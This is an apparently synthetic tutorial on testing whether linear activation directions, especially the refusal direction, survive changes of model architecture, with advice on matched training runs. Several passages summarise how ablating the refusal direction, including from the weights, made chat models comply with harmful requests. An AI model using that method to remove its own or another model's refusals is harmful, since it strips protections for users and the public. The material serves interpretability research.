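# Testing whether linear directions survive a change of architecture: how to design matched-model experiments

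## Linear directions, and why comparing released models does not settle the question

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position computes a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it produces a vector, typically with thousands of entries, for each position at each layer. These vectors are called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, have repeatedly found that a concept or behaviour, such as sentiment, truth, humour or the refusal of harmful requests, lines up with one direction in the space of activations. A linear direction is a vector whose presence in the activations tracks one concept or behaviour, and may control it.

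Nearly all of this evidence comes from transformers, so it is unclear whether such directions are specific to that architecture or arise in anything that learns to predict text. To test this directly, researchers could run an architecture ablation, in which they retrain the model with only one component changed and then look for the same directions. They have mostly compared already released models instead, which costs far less, but those models differ in much more than architecture.

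### The residual stream and two ways to edit it

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. With x_l for the stream at the start of layer l, and F_l for whatever the layer computes,

x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l).

The sum starts as the token's embedding, which is a learned vector. After the last layer, a matrix turns the sum into scores for the next token. Later layers receive the output of earlier ones only through this sum, so researchers usually look for directions and change them there.

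Let r be a direction of length 1. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along r:

x' = x − r(r·x).

Steering adds a chosen amount of r, where the number α sets the strength and the sign:

x' = x + αr.

A three-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how ablation and steering differ. Take x = (3, 1, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then r·x = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the part of x along r is (1.56, 2.08, 0). Ablation leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), whose dot product with r is 0. Steering with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6, 2) and raises the dot product from 2.6 to 4.6. Suppose a second prompt had a dot product of −1. Ablation would set both dot products to 0 and remove the distinction between the prompts along r, whereas steering would move them to 4.6 and 1 and keep the gap. The ablation formula also requires r to have length 1. With (3, 4, 0), which points the same way but has length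 5, it would subtract 25 times the correct amount.

### The refusal direction

The best-known result of this kind concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, all transformers, from five families and with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used the difference-in-means method, taking the difference between the average residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and the average over 128 harmless ones. This gives a candidate vector at every layer for each of several token positions, and they kept the one that worked best on a separate validation set.

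They then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every position. The models, which had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, now complied with many of them. Adding the vector at the single layer it came from made models refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. Ablation did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, it changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points, though scores on a fourth test, TruthfulQA, fell in all five models.

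Later work has questioned whether a single direction mediates refusal. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction that mediates a behaviour should induce it when added and suppress it when ablated. One vector may do only the first. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its refusal directions differently, by averaging several features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many rarely active parts.

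A more basic difficulty is that ablating a direction may not remove the concept. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained linear classifiers, or probes, to read a quantity such as the parity of a bit string from small models' activations, ablated the probe's direction, and then trained a fresh probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the fresh probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. For example, if a model stores the same fact twice, as h = (y, y), deleting the first coordinate disables a probe that reads it, but the fact remains in the second. A large effect from ablation therefore means that the model is fragile to the loss of that direction, not that the concept is gone. Nor does a null effect mean that the model had no use for the concept. Jiang did not test refusal, but the argument does not depend on the task.

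### Three components that can change

Residual topology is the first candidate. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the single running sum with several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) writes the update as x_{l+1} = H_res x_l + H_postᵀ F_l(H_pre x_l), where x_l is a stack of n vectors. The matrix H_pre blends the streams into one input for the layer, H_post distributes the layer's output back among them, and H_res mixes the streams with one another. The manifold-constrained version (mHC) forces H_res to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to one. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explains that this keeps the pathway stable and still lets the streams interact. The formula for directional ablation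 takes one vector x, so an experimenter working with four streams has to decide what counts as the direction.

The token mixer is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. In a transformer this is attention, which lets each position draw on all the earlier ones. Mamba, a state-space model, instead carries forward a compressed summary that it updates at each token by amounts that depend on the input, after a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. RWKV is a recurrent design built on a form of linear attention. These designs change how information moves between positions but keep the sum over layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, write Mamba's update as x_{l+1} = x_l + Mamba(x_l), the same form as the transformer's. The ablation and steering formulas therefore apply to Mamba unchanged, which is one reason most comparisons so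 far have focused on the token mixer.

Normalization rescales activations to keep their size in a workable range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Models also differ in where they normalize. Most recent transformers normalize the input to each layer and leave the stream as a plain sum, whereas the original 2017 transformer normalized after each addition, so every layer rescaled everything already in the stream. Even when only the layer inputs are normalized, steering along one direction can change what the next layer receives along others. In the example above, the third coordinate stays at 2 when α = 2, but after RMSNorm the next layer receives 0.65 there instead of 0.93, because the whole vector has grown.

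### Where linearity might come from

Which of these components should matter depends on why directions exist in the first place, and there are at least two accounts.

One explanation traces linear directions to the training objective. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, describe text by a set of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open, and the next token settles them all. The network learns a vector f for each context and g for each token, and the probability of a token grows with exp(f·g). Some pairs of tokens, such as "king" and "queen", differ in only one concept. The log-odds between the two tokens in a given context is the dot product of f with the difference of their g vectors. If that log-odds is the same for every such pair, in every context that leaves the concept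 open, all the differences have the same dot product with all those f vectors. The differences must therefore be parallel within the space that the f vectors span, so the concept has a direction.

Equal log-odds is a strong assumption, and their second argument does not require it. When a context determines the concept's value, training has to push the probability of the wrong token towards zero. This amounts to a classification problem, and gradient descent on such problems is known to move towards the solution with the widest margin. They prove that, with f held fixed, the cosine between the differences tends to 1.

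They conclude that linear structure is "not specific to the choice of model architecture". The proof does not fully support this, because its mathematical model treats f and g as lookup tables. It has no layers, mixer or normalization, so it could not reveal a dependence on any of them. The theorems also concern the vectors at the model's output, while experimenters usually take refusal directions from earlier layers. The check on a real model used LLaMA-2, a transformer. They do show that the objective and the optimizer can be enough to produce linear structure. It may not require next-token prediction in particular. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that steering changes refusal in models that fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. Such models usually still learn by assigning probabilities to tokens, so this result is compatible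 with a broader version of the account.

The other account attributes linear directions to the additive residual stream. A vector that layer 5 adds to the stream is still there at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it, and later layers read the sum through matrices, which act on each part of it separately. A fixed direction is therefore a simple convention for passing information, since one layer can write along it and any later layer can read it. On this account, changing the number of streams or normalizing after each addition could disturb the directions, but replacing attention with a state-space scan should have little effect on them. If the training objective produces the directions instead, none of the three changes should have much effect.

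Evidence from existing models does not distinguish between the two accounts. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found that steering and related tools work to a fair degree in Mamba and RWKV. But both designs keep the additive stream and both learn to predict the next token, so the result would be expected under either account.

A network without a residual stream is more informative. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units, an older type of recurrent network, to memorize a short sequence of symbols and repeat it. They then tried to swap one stored symbol for another by editing a linear subspace of the hidden state. This never worked with 48 or 64 hidden units. These small networks stored each symbol at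 a magnitude that depended on its position in the sequence, so every direction carried information about several symbols at once. An edit that took the magnitudes into account succeeded 83% of the time at 48 units and 87% at 64. The linear edit succeeded more often in larger networks, working 18% of the time at 256 units, 91% at 512 and 100% at 1,024.

This does not prove that architecture determines whether a representation is linear, because the architecture, task and training data were the same at every size, and the representation went from non-linear to linear as the network grew. Someone comparing a small recurrent network with a large transformer would have attributed the difference to recurrence, when at least part of it was due to width. The task is also far from ordinary language. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems right to call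 the linear representation hypothesis "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

### Four claims inside "the direction generalises"

Someone who says that the refusal direction generalises to a new architecture may mean any of the following.

1. Existence: some direction in the new model's activations tracks the concept.
2. Recovery: the protocol that found the direction in the old model finds it in the new one without changes.
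3. Control: ablating the direction, or steering along it, changes behaviour as strongly as before.
4. Correspondence: the new direction matches the old one once a suitable map has carried it from one activation space to the other.

Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the next. Recovery can fail because of a coding mistake even when the direction exists. In common software, a Mamba block returns its own output and the accumulated stream as two separate items, and Jiang warns that the stored stream on its own is one block out of date. It differs from the true value by about 31% in relative size in the middle of the network, and by over 90% at either end. An experimenter who reads only the stored stream may wrongly report that the direction is absent.

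The existence of a linear direction does not guarantee that it can be used to control a model either. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured how many dimensions a probe needs to read facts such as a person's occupation, and found closely matched numbers for transformers and state-space models. That is good evidence that both encode such facts in subspaces of similar size, but they did not test whether editing those subspaces changes what the models write. Where researchers have tested steering, its strength has varied. Strengths are also hard to compare across models, because adding a vector of length 5 is a proportionally larger change in a model with smaller activations.

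Correspondence is the most demanding of the four. The coordinates of a residual stream are arbitrary, because rotating them all and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's computation unchanged. Two training runs therefore have no common axes, even when the architecture is identical, and the cosine between their refusal directions is meaningless until some map relates the two spaces. A rotation fitted on paired activations can provide such a map. Crosscoders provide another kind of shared description by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Two models could also control refusal equally well through directions that do not correspond, for example if one direction tracks the topic of a request and the other tracks its wording.

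### Why released models cannot separate architecture from everything else

Two released models with different architectures nearly always differ in their training text, tokenizer, size, and post-training (the stage that teaches a model to chat and refuse). They also come from different random seeds. Any of these differences could strengthen, weaken, or move a direction.

Such effects can be large even among transformers. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B and Qwen 7B, after which Llama-2 complied with 22.6% of harmful requests from a standard benchmark and Qwen with 79.2%. If one of the two had been a state-space model, this 57-point gap would have looked like an effect of architecture. But when they also dropped the default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the rates were 79.9% for Llama-2 and 74.8% for Qwen.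 They suspect that Llama-2 had kept refusing because its system prompt explicitly told it to avoid harmful content.

Paulo and colleagues compared the recurrent model RWKV-v5 with the transformer Llama-2-7b-chat, both at about 7 billion parameters, and found smaller steering effects on refusal and sycophancy in RWKV-v5. But Llama-2-7b-chat had been through its developer's safety training, while RWKV-v5 had only been fine-tuned by Paulo and colleagues on a public chat dataset. One might expect steering to have less effect on refusal in a model with less refusal training, whatever its token mixer.

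Agreement between released models is no more conclusive than disagreement, although people tend to question it less. Models from different developers learn from overlapping web text and produce similar refusals; Arditi and colleagues could detect refusals across all 13 models with a single list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Similar data might produce similar directions even if the difference in architecture tended to make them differ. The effects of architecture and training can also cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state-space scan makes ablation 20 points less effective, but the developer happened to post-train the state-space model on unusually uniform refusals, which make ablation 20 points more effective. The two released models would agree exactly, and it would be wrong to conclude that architecture makes no difference.

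Adding more models helps only if the models' other differences vary independently of architecture, and at present they do not. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares refusal across attention, state-space, recurrent and hybrid models, but both pure state-space models in its main line-up are from the Falcon family, and the recurrent class has only one checkpoint.

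### What researchers have done so far

Some comparisons hold more fixed than others. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Oruganti, 2026) compares Pythia-70m with Mamba-130m, which is nearly twice as large. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz chose better-matched pairs, Pythia with Mamba and Falcon with FalconMamba. The models in each pair share a tokenizer and are similar in size, but Mamba-1.4B has twice as many layers as Pythia-1.4B (the midpoints are layers 24 and 12). Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's cleanest evidence comes from one hybrid model, Jamba2, in which the share of variance along the leading direction jumps after each attention layer and declines over the Mamba layers that follow. Data cannot explain this pattern, because all the layers share a tokenizer, a training set and a training run. However, the pattern concerns the overall shape of the activations,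 not the direction of any particular concept.

The most closely matched released pair for steering is Paulo and colleagues' pairing of Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer. Both models were trained on the same corpus, SlimPajama, and then given the same chat fine-tuning. At the best layer, steering shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and barely moved refusal in either. With one training run per architecture, the difference of 0.05 could easily be due to variation between seeds.

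Jiang's *Refit the Probe* comes closest to a controlled experiment. It trains a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 from scratch at roughly 830,000 parameters each, on the same tasks and with four seeds, and reads and edits the same tensor in all of them. It aims to test whether ablation is a valid measurement, using formal tasks such as tracking parity or the depth of nested brackets. The models never learn language, so they have no refusal direction or anything like it to compare.

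As of late 2026, no published study appears to have both trained language models that differ in one component, with several seeds each, and compared the same directions using ablation, steering and crosscoders. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

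## Training models that differ in one component

No published set of models meets these conditions, so the experimenter has to train one. In an architecture ablation, the experimenter copies the baseline transformer's training recipe, changes one component, and trains both versions with several random seeds each. Each architecture, with all its seeds, forms one arm of the experiment. Replacing a component usually also changes the number of parameters, the training speed or the best learning rate, so the experimenter has to decide which of these to hold fixed and which to report.

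### The shared recipe

All arms need the same tokenizer, because loss per token means something different when the tokens are longer and because later comparisons pair activations at the same position of the same prompt. A large vocabulary can also take up most of a small model's parameters. Llama 3's tokenizer has 128,256 entries, so in a model with 768-dimensional activations the embedding table alone would hold 98 million parameters, about two thirds of a 150-million-parameter model. A vocabulary of 32,000 needs only 25 million. Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models to compare architectures in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, and for this reason used the smaller Llama 2 vocabulary for models below 8 billion parameters.

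The arms should also be trained on the same data in the same order. Training programs often use one random-number generator to draw the initial weights and then shuffle the data. Architectures with different numbers of weights use up different amounts of randomness before the shuffle, so the same seed gives them different data orders. Giving the data order its own seed, or saving the order to a file, prevents this. Each weight matrix can also get a seed derived from its name, so that the parts the arms share start out identical. These steps reduce noise in the comparison, because fluctuations that both arms share cancel when one loss curve is subtracted from the other. Allen-Zhu trained two recurrent designs on identical batches, and the loss curves of the final versions line up even in their small rises and falls.

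Equal depth means that layer 12 of 24 is at the same position in every arm. Equal width means that directions in every arm have the same number of coordinates, which is necessary for a rotation to map a direction from one model to another.

The remaining settings are the optimizer, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule. Many recipes lower the learning rate along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at the planned end of training. Much of the improvement comes as the rate falls, so a checkpoint from the middle of such a run is unfinished. A warmup-stable-decay schedule instead holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. An experimenter can then take any checkpoint from the constant phase, decay the rate over a short stretch of further training, and get a finished model for that number of tokens.

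### What one change brings with it

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced most of a transformer's attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent token mixer. Gated DeltaNet needs longer value vectors than attention and a few extra parameters to control how strongly it writes to its memory. With the transformer's 32 heads (the parallel units inside a layer) and residual stream width of 4,096, the new model had 7.7 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion and trained about 4% more slowly. They removed two heads, which reduced the model to 7.0 billion parameters and made it slightly faster than the transformer, but also narrowed its residual stream to 3,840. The two models were then similar in size and speed but differed in width.

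Matching models can change the architecture being tested. Mamba-2 normally has no feed-forward network (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and has twice as many layers instead. To give all models the same depth, Allen-Zhu replaced every second Mamba-2 layer with an MLP, and cautions that the conclusions apply to this variant.

Changing the residual stream also has side effects. In *mHC-SSM* (2026), Mutlu, Doğan and Tuncer trained a small state-space model on WikiText-2 with a single stream and with several streams under the mHC constraint, using the same training settings. Moving to several streams reduced throughput from 1,026 to 965 tokens per second, raised peak memory from 2,365 to 2,568 MB, and lowered validation loss from 6.35 to 6.24. If the two models had different directions, the cause might be the topology or simply that one model was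 better. A third version added capacity through small adapters for the separate streams, which lowered the loss by about as much again, to 6.14.

An accurate description of an arm includes every change, such as "Gated DeltaNet with 6% less width" rather than just "Gated DeltaNet". If a side effect could confound the comparison, an extra arm can isolate it. For example, if the new component adds 10% more parameters, the experimenter can train a baseline with a 10% larger MLP budget. As a further check, the experimenter can train an arm with a change that should have no effect.

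### Matching by parameters, compute, tokens or loss

There are four obvious quantities to equalize: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, the training compute C, and the final loss L. A common rule puts the compute at

C ≈ 6ND.

The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much computation. By this estimate, two models with the same number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) use equal compute. Their real compute may differ because the estimate leaves out the computation needed to compare positions in attention.

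Loss is an outcome, not a setting. If one architecture learns more from each token, equal N and D have to produce unequal losses. Merrill and colleagues measured this by fitting

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to small transformers and hybrids, where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B came to 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The other coefficients were too close to tell apart. If one treats those as equal, two models of the same size reach the same loss when the hybrid sees (83.7/94.9)^(1/0.22) ≈ 0.57 times as many tokens. In this case, no experimenter could equalize all four quantities.

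| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Width, number of heads, speed, loss |
| Compute | Tokens seen, if one arm costs more per token |
| Tokens | Final loss |
| Final loss | Tokens seen, or parameters |

Merrill and colleagues instead fixed the number of layers, the number of heads and the width of their small models, and let the parameter count vary. Two of their hybrids at the nominal 760-million size had 948 and 932 million parameters. This does little harm to a scaling law, because the fit uses the true counts. Fixing the same dimensions is probably also right for studying directions, since equal width and depth make the later comparisons much simpler. A parameter-matched control arm can then account for the extra parameters.

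A report is most useful if it gives each result at both equal tokens and equal loss. The equal-token result shows the effect of swapping only the component, including any effect of the new model being further along in its learning. The equal-loss result removes most of the effect of that difference in learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after 3 billion tokens, ablating a sentiment direction lowers accuracy on a sentiment task by 30 points in the baseline and 38 points in a state-space model. The state-space model reaches the baseline's final loss after 2.4 billion tokens, when ablation lowers its accuracy by 31 points. Most of the eight-point gap then came from the state-space model being further along in its learning, a point the baseline might also have reached with more data.

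The experimenter takes the final loss of the worst arm as the target and branches each better arm at an earlier point. The loss drops during the decay, so finding the right point takes a few trial branches. It is best to choose one token count per arm, based on the average over its seeds. A separate count for each seed would train the worst runs longest and hide some of the variation the seeds are meant to measure.

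Models with equal loss can still differ in ability, because loss averages over everything in the text. Allen-Zhu gave models five statements of people's birth years, scattered through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. The 8-billion-parameter recurrent models matched the two transformers of that size on standard benchmarks, but none of them got more than 68% of the years right, while both transformers scored above 97%. If a direction depends on something mentioned much earlier in the prompt, a weak effect in a recurrent model may be a failure of recall. Experimenters should therefore check that each model can do the task before comparing how the models represent it.

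### Shared or separate hyperparameters

Using one learning rate for every arm can bias the comparison against the new architecture, because the shared value has usually been tuned for the baseline and may suit the new architecture badly. Researchers who tune their own method but leave the baseline at its defaults bias the comparison in their method's favor. In an example Allen-Zhu cites from work on optimizers, Wen and colleagues found that claimed savings of 29–50% shrank to at most 9% at 1.2 billion parameters once the baseline had been tuned properly.

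Tuning the learning rate separately for each arm fixes this, but the arms then differ in learning rate as well as architecture. The learning rate might itself affect how sharply a model separates concepts, so researchers could not tell whether it or the architecture had changed a direction.

A small grid of learning rates avoids the choice between shared and separate tuning. The experimenter trains every arm at the same two or three rates, chosen so that the grid contains the best rate for each arm, and can then compare the arms both at equal rates and at their best rates. Allen-Zhu did this for Canon layers, short convolutions that mix each position with the three before it. In all eight pairs with equal learning rates, the transformer with Canon layers had the higher average on 13 standard benchmarks. The result was the same under shared and separate tuning, and experimenters studying directions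 should aim for results that also hold under both.

Experimenters should pick the learning rate for each arm by validation loss alone, because picking the rate at which steering works best selects for the outcome being measured. Allen-Zhu also swept learning rates instead of repeating runs with different seeds, because a single 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000. With small models, experimenters can afford to do both.

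### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 as a near-matched pair

Experiments at 7 billion parameters will probably have to use released models, and the best pair at present comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Olmo 3 7B is a transformer in which three of every four layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeps full attention in the remaining quarter. Merrill and colleagues call the comparison "largely clean", but the two models also differ in several other ways.

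| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token mixer in 75% of layers | Sliding-window attention | Gated DeltaNet |
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Heads and width | 32 and 4,096 | 30 and 3,840 |
| Pretraining data | Mix for Olmo 3 7B | Improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning-rate schedule | Piecewise | Cosine, down to 10% of the peak |
| Mid-training | Original data and batch size | Extra filtering, doubled batch size, two runs merged |
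| Long-context method | YaRN | DroPE |

Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected data after the main pretraining, and long-context extension then teaches the model to handle longer inputs. On RULER, a test of long-context ability, Olmo Hybrid beats Olmo 3 by 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but the two models differ in extension method as well as architecture. Olmo 3 uses YaRN, which rescales the model's position encoding for longer inputs, and Olmo Hybrid uses DroPE, which removes the encoding. When Merrill and colleagues used YaRN for the hybrid too, its lead was 6.0 points, so more than half of the original difference came from the change of method.

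It makes sense to compare directions in the two models at the end of pretraining, before these later stages, though their pretraining data still differs. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends when they trained an early version of the hybrid on the original mix. This is reassuring about benchmark scores, but less so about a direction for toxic language, for example, which could depend on how a data filter treats toxic pages.

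The hybrid reached Olmo 3's Common Crawl loss with 35% fewer tokens, so an equal-loss comparison with Olmo 3's final checkpoint in a 6-trillion-token run needs a hybrid checkpoint from about 0.65 × 6 = 3.9 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, or about 3.1 trillion, so it is ahead on knowledge when the two models have equal loss. Their learning rates also differ. If the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak, it is still about 35% of the peak at the hybrid checkpoint, while Olmo 3's final checkpoint has reached the end of the decay. Pairing the hybrid with an earlier Olmo 3 checkpoint should reduce this mismatch, because the two schedules are closest early in training.

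The checkpoints for such a comparison should be public. Ai2 (2026) announced that it was releasing all the weights, intermediate checkpoints and training code for the hybrid. According to the model pages for Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* and Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B*, each pretraining checkpoint is a separate revision named after its training step, and a few lines of code list them all. To find the checkpoint nearest 3.9 trillion tokens, an experimenter has to divide that number by the tokens per step and look for the closest revision. It helps to list the revisions before planning around a particular step, because some may be missing. A user called Neelectric found seven steps that seemed to be missing from the checkpoints of OLMo 2, an earlier release.

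Testing refusal requires post-trained models. Merrill and colleagues gave the hybrid much of Olmo 3's post-training, with identical data for the last two stages but added examples of tool use in the first. They did not look at safety behaviour, so a comparison of refusal in this pair would be new. An experimenter making that comparison could easily mistake rounding error for a weaker direction. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply under the usual software optimizations, apparently because rounding errors build up as the recurrent layers update their memory. Storing that memory in 32-bit precision largely restored the scores.

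Ai2 trained each architecture only once, so a moderate difference between the two models could be seed variation, as with Mamba and BTLM, whichever checkpoints are compared. The pair is still useful for rehearsing the measurements and for showing that a direction exists in a hybrid of realistic size.

### Noise at small scale and the synthetic remedy

Researchers can train small models many times, but these models may be too small to reveal differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu (2025) argues in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, the earlier of the two papers on Canon layers, that this is normal in academic research on architectures. Such research often uses models of about 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At that scale, a new initialization or a reshuffling of the data can change benchmark accuracy by 2–4 points, while reported improvements are often about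 2 points. Models trained at this scale also lack some abilities entirely. If a model can only guess at two-step questions, its score can't show which architecture would be better at them.

Allen-Zhu's remedy is to pretrain models on artificial tasks that each isolate one ability. In one task, Depo, the model reads a shuffled list of links such as 5→2, 7→5 and 2→7, then has to say which number is k steps from a given start. Two steps from 5 lead to 7. The model must answer without writing down the intermediate steps, and the experimenter can make the task harder by lengthening the list or raising k. Another task, Capo, measures how many bits of information about invented people a model stores per parameter. Three more cover branching dependencies, arithmetic on memorized facts, and grammatical structure. Because the experimenter can generate unlimited examples and adjust their difficulty,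 differences between architectures become visible in models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

Part 4.2 tested whether these differences also appear in ordinary pretraining at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and many did. Adding Canon layers to a transformer had made no clear difference at academic scale, but at this scale it raised the benchmark average by 0.8–1.5 points. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers needed about 28% fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU accuracy. In each of four settings, both runs with Canon layers beat both runs without. If the layers had no effect and the runs were independent, this would happen with probability (1/6)⁴, or about 1 in 1,300. The runs shared a seed and a data order, so this figure is only a rough guide.

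On the simplest two-step question, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat the 33% expected from guessing, scoring about 50%, so even runs costing $100,000 each were not enough to rank the architectures on this ability. Allen-Zhu had also changed the training corpus since the earlier paper, and does not claim to know whether the extra tokens or the better text brought out the differences. The transformers with Canon layers also used a reduced position encoding, so those pairs differ in two components. Still, it seems right that a null result from a small experiment often means the experiment could not have detected the effect.

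How far this applies to directions is an open question. Benchmark scores count right and wrong answers to questions that are hard for small models. The effect of an ablation is continuous, can be averaged over thousands of prompts, and can be measured on an easy task, such as judging whether a review is positive. It may be much less noisy than a benchmark score, but it could also vary more between training runs, and the only way to find out is to repeat the runs.

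Whatever the main training text, an experimenter could borrow from the synthetic approach by adding a planted concept to every arm's data, for example thousands of invented people who each belong to one of two guilds, described in many different phrasings. Every arm would then have the same opportunity to learn the concept, and the experimenter would know exactly how often each fact had occurred. If a guild direction failed to appear in one arm, a difference in training data could not be the reason. However, a finding about guilds might not extend to behaviour that a model learns in post-training, such as refusal.

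### Components that interact

Changing one component at a time gives a clear answer only if that component's effect does not depend on the others. This condition fails badly in Allen-Zhu's 1.3-billion-parameter models. GLA5 and GDN2 are improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. Gated linear attention lets its memory fade and adds each new item, whereas Gated DeltaNet first reads what its memory already holds and writes only the correction. The table gives the benchmark averages for GLA5 and GDN2 with and without Canon layers.

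| | GLA5 | GDN2 | GDN2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Canon layers | 56.9 | 58.0 | +1.1 |
| With Canon layers | 59.7 | 59.4 | −0.3 |

An experimenter who saw only the first row would conclude that the correction rule adds 1.1 points, while one who saw only the second would conclude that it adds nothing. Canon layers add 2.8 points to GLA5 and 1.4 to GDN2, and the interaction is the difference between these gains, 1.4 points. Allen-Zhu interprets this to mean that much of the correction rule's contribution is mixing between neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers supply more directly.

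A factorial design trains every combination, so it can measure such interactions. It also uses runs efficiently. With two components and five seeds per combination, there are 20 runs, and the estimate of each component's average effect uses ten runs with the component and ten without. If four separate arms each changed a different thing, each comparison would use only five runs per arm. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added component, so three components need eight arms. Training only half of the combinations makes each component's own effect impossible to separate from the interaction of the other two, so it is a poor choice when the goal is to measure interactions.

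Repeated seeds matter even more here, because an interaction is a difference between differences and adds up the noise from four arms. Merrill and colleagues crossed two details of Gated DeltaNet, an output gate and the sign that certain values in its memory update may take, and trained one model for each combination at each size. In hybrids with nominally 760 million parameters, removing the gate raised the error by 0.003–0.004 bits per byte with either sign. At 370 million, removing it raised the error by 0.002 with one sign and lowered it by 0.033 with the other. This looks more like a single bad run than a real interaction at that size, but there is no way to know without a second seed.

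For a first study of directions, a baseline and three single changes are probably enough. If two of the changes shift the same linear direction, the experimenter can complete a two-by-two design by adding one arm that combines them.

### Altering a trained model instead

Taking a trained model, replacing one component, and continuing training briefly would require far less compute. DroPE is an example. Merrill and colleagues removed the rotary position encoding, which lets attention depend on the distance between two tokens, after mid-training and then trained on 100 billion more tokens. At a context length of 4,000 tokens, the model scored 92.2 on RULER, against 92.8 for the version that kept the encoding and used YaRN. The network had adapted to losing a component it had used throughout its earlier training.

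Yet 100 billion tokens are less than 2% of what the model had already been trained on. It had formed any directions it already had with the encoding in place. If a direction survives the removal of a component, the model can maintain it without that component. This doesn't show that a model trained without the component would have developed the direction, which is mostly what the question about architecture concerns. If the direction disappears, removing the component may have done general damage that further training had not yet repaired.

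The method is still useful as a quick screen. The two versions of Olmo Hybrid came from the same pretraining run and differ only in their last stage, so they are better matched than Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3. Experimenters should always continue training an unaltered copy on the same tokens, because the extra training alone can move directions. The screen also works only for components whose removal a network can recover from. Replacing one residual stream with four, or attention with a recurrent layer, introduces new weights that must be trained almost from scratch.

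### What the experiment costs

Take a model with 150 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for spending compute well. One run costs

6 × (1.5 × 10⁸) × (3 × 10⁹) = 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Four arms with five seeds each make 20 runs and 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The number of seeds is a placeholder here, because the right number depends on how much the results vary.

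Allen-Zhu needed about 5,200 hours on an H200 graphics processor to train each billion parameters on a trillion tokens. At that rate, the 20 runs would take about 47 hours on one H200 and cost a little over $100. A realistic estimate is several times higher, because small models use the hardware less efficiently and new components often lack optimized code. Tuning with three learning rates per arm and one seed each would add 12 runs, bringing the total to 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The branches for the equal-loss comparison would add a few per cent each. By comparison, a single pretraining run of Olmo Hybrid took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the 20 main runs would.

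These runs use little enough compute to be repeated many times, but they don't produce capable models. Each uses about 1/290 of the compute of one of the 1.3-billion-parameter runs that Allen-Zhu considers too noisy for benchmarks. Sentiment, topic, the language of a text or a planted concept are therefore safer targets than refusal, which a model this small could learn only as a shallow habit during fine-tuning.

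If money is left over, it is better spent on a second model size than on a fifth arm. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so repeating the 20 runs at 760 million parameters takes about 26 times as much compute, or roughly 1,200 processor-hours. A second size would help guard against confusing the effects of width with those of architecture, a problem that Csordás and colleagues' recurrent networks illustrate.

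## Extracting the same directions with a fixed protocol

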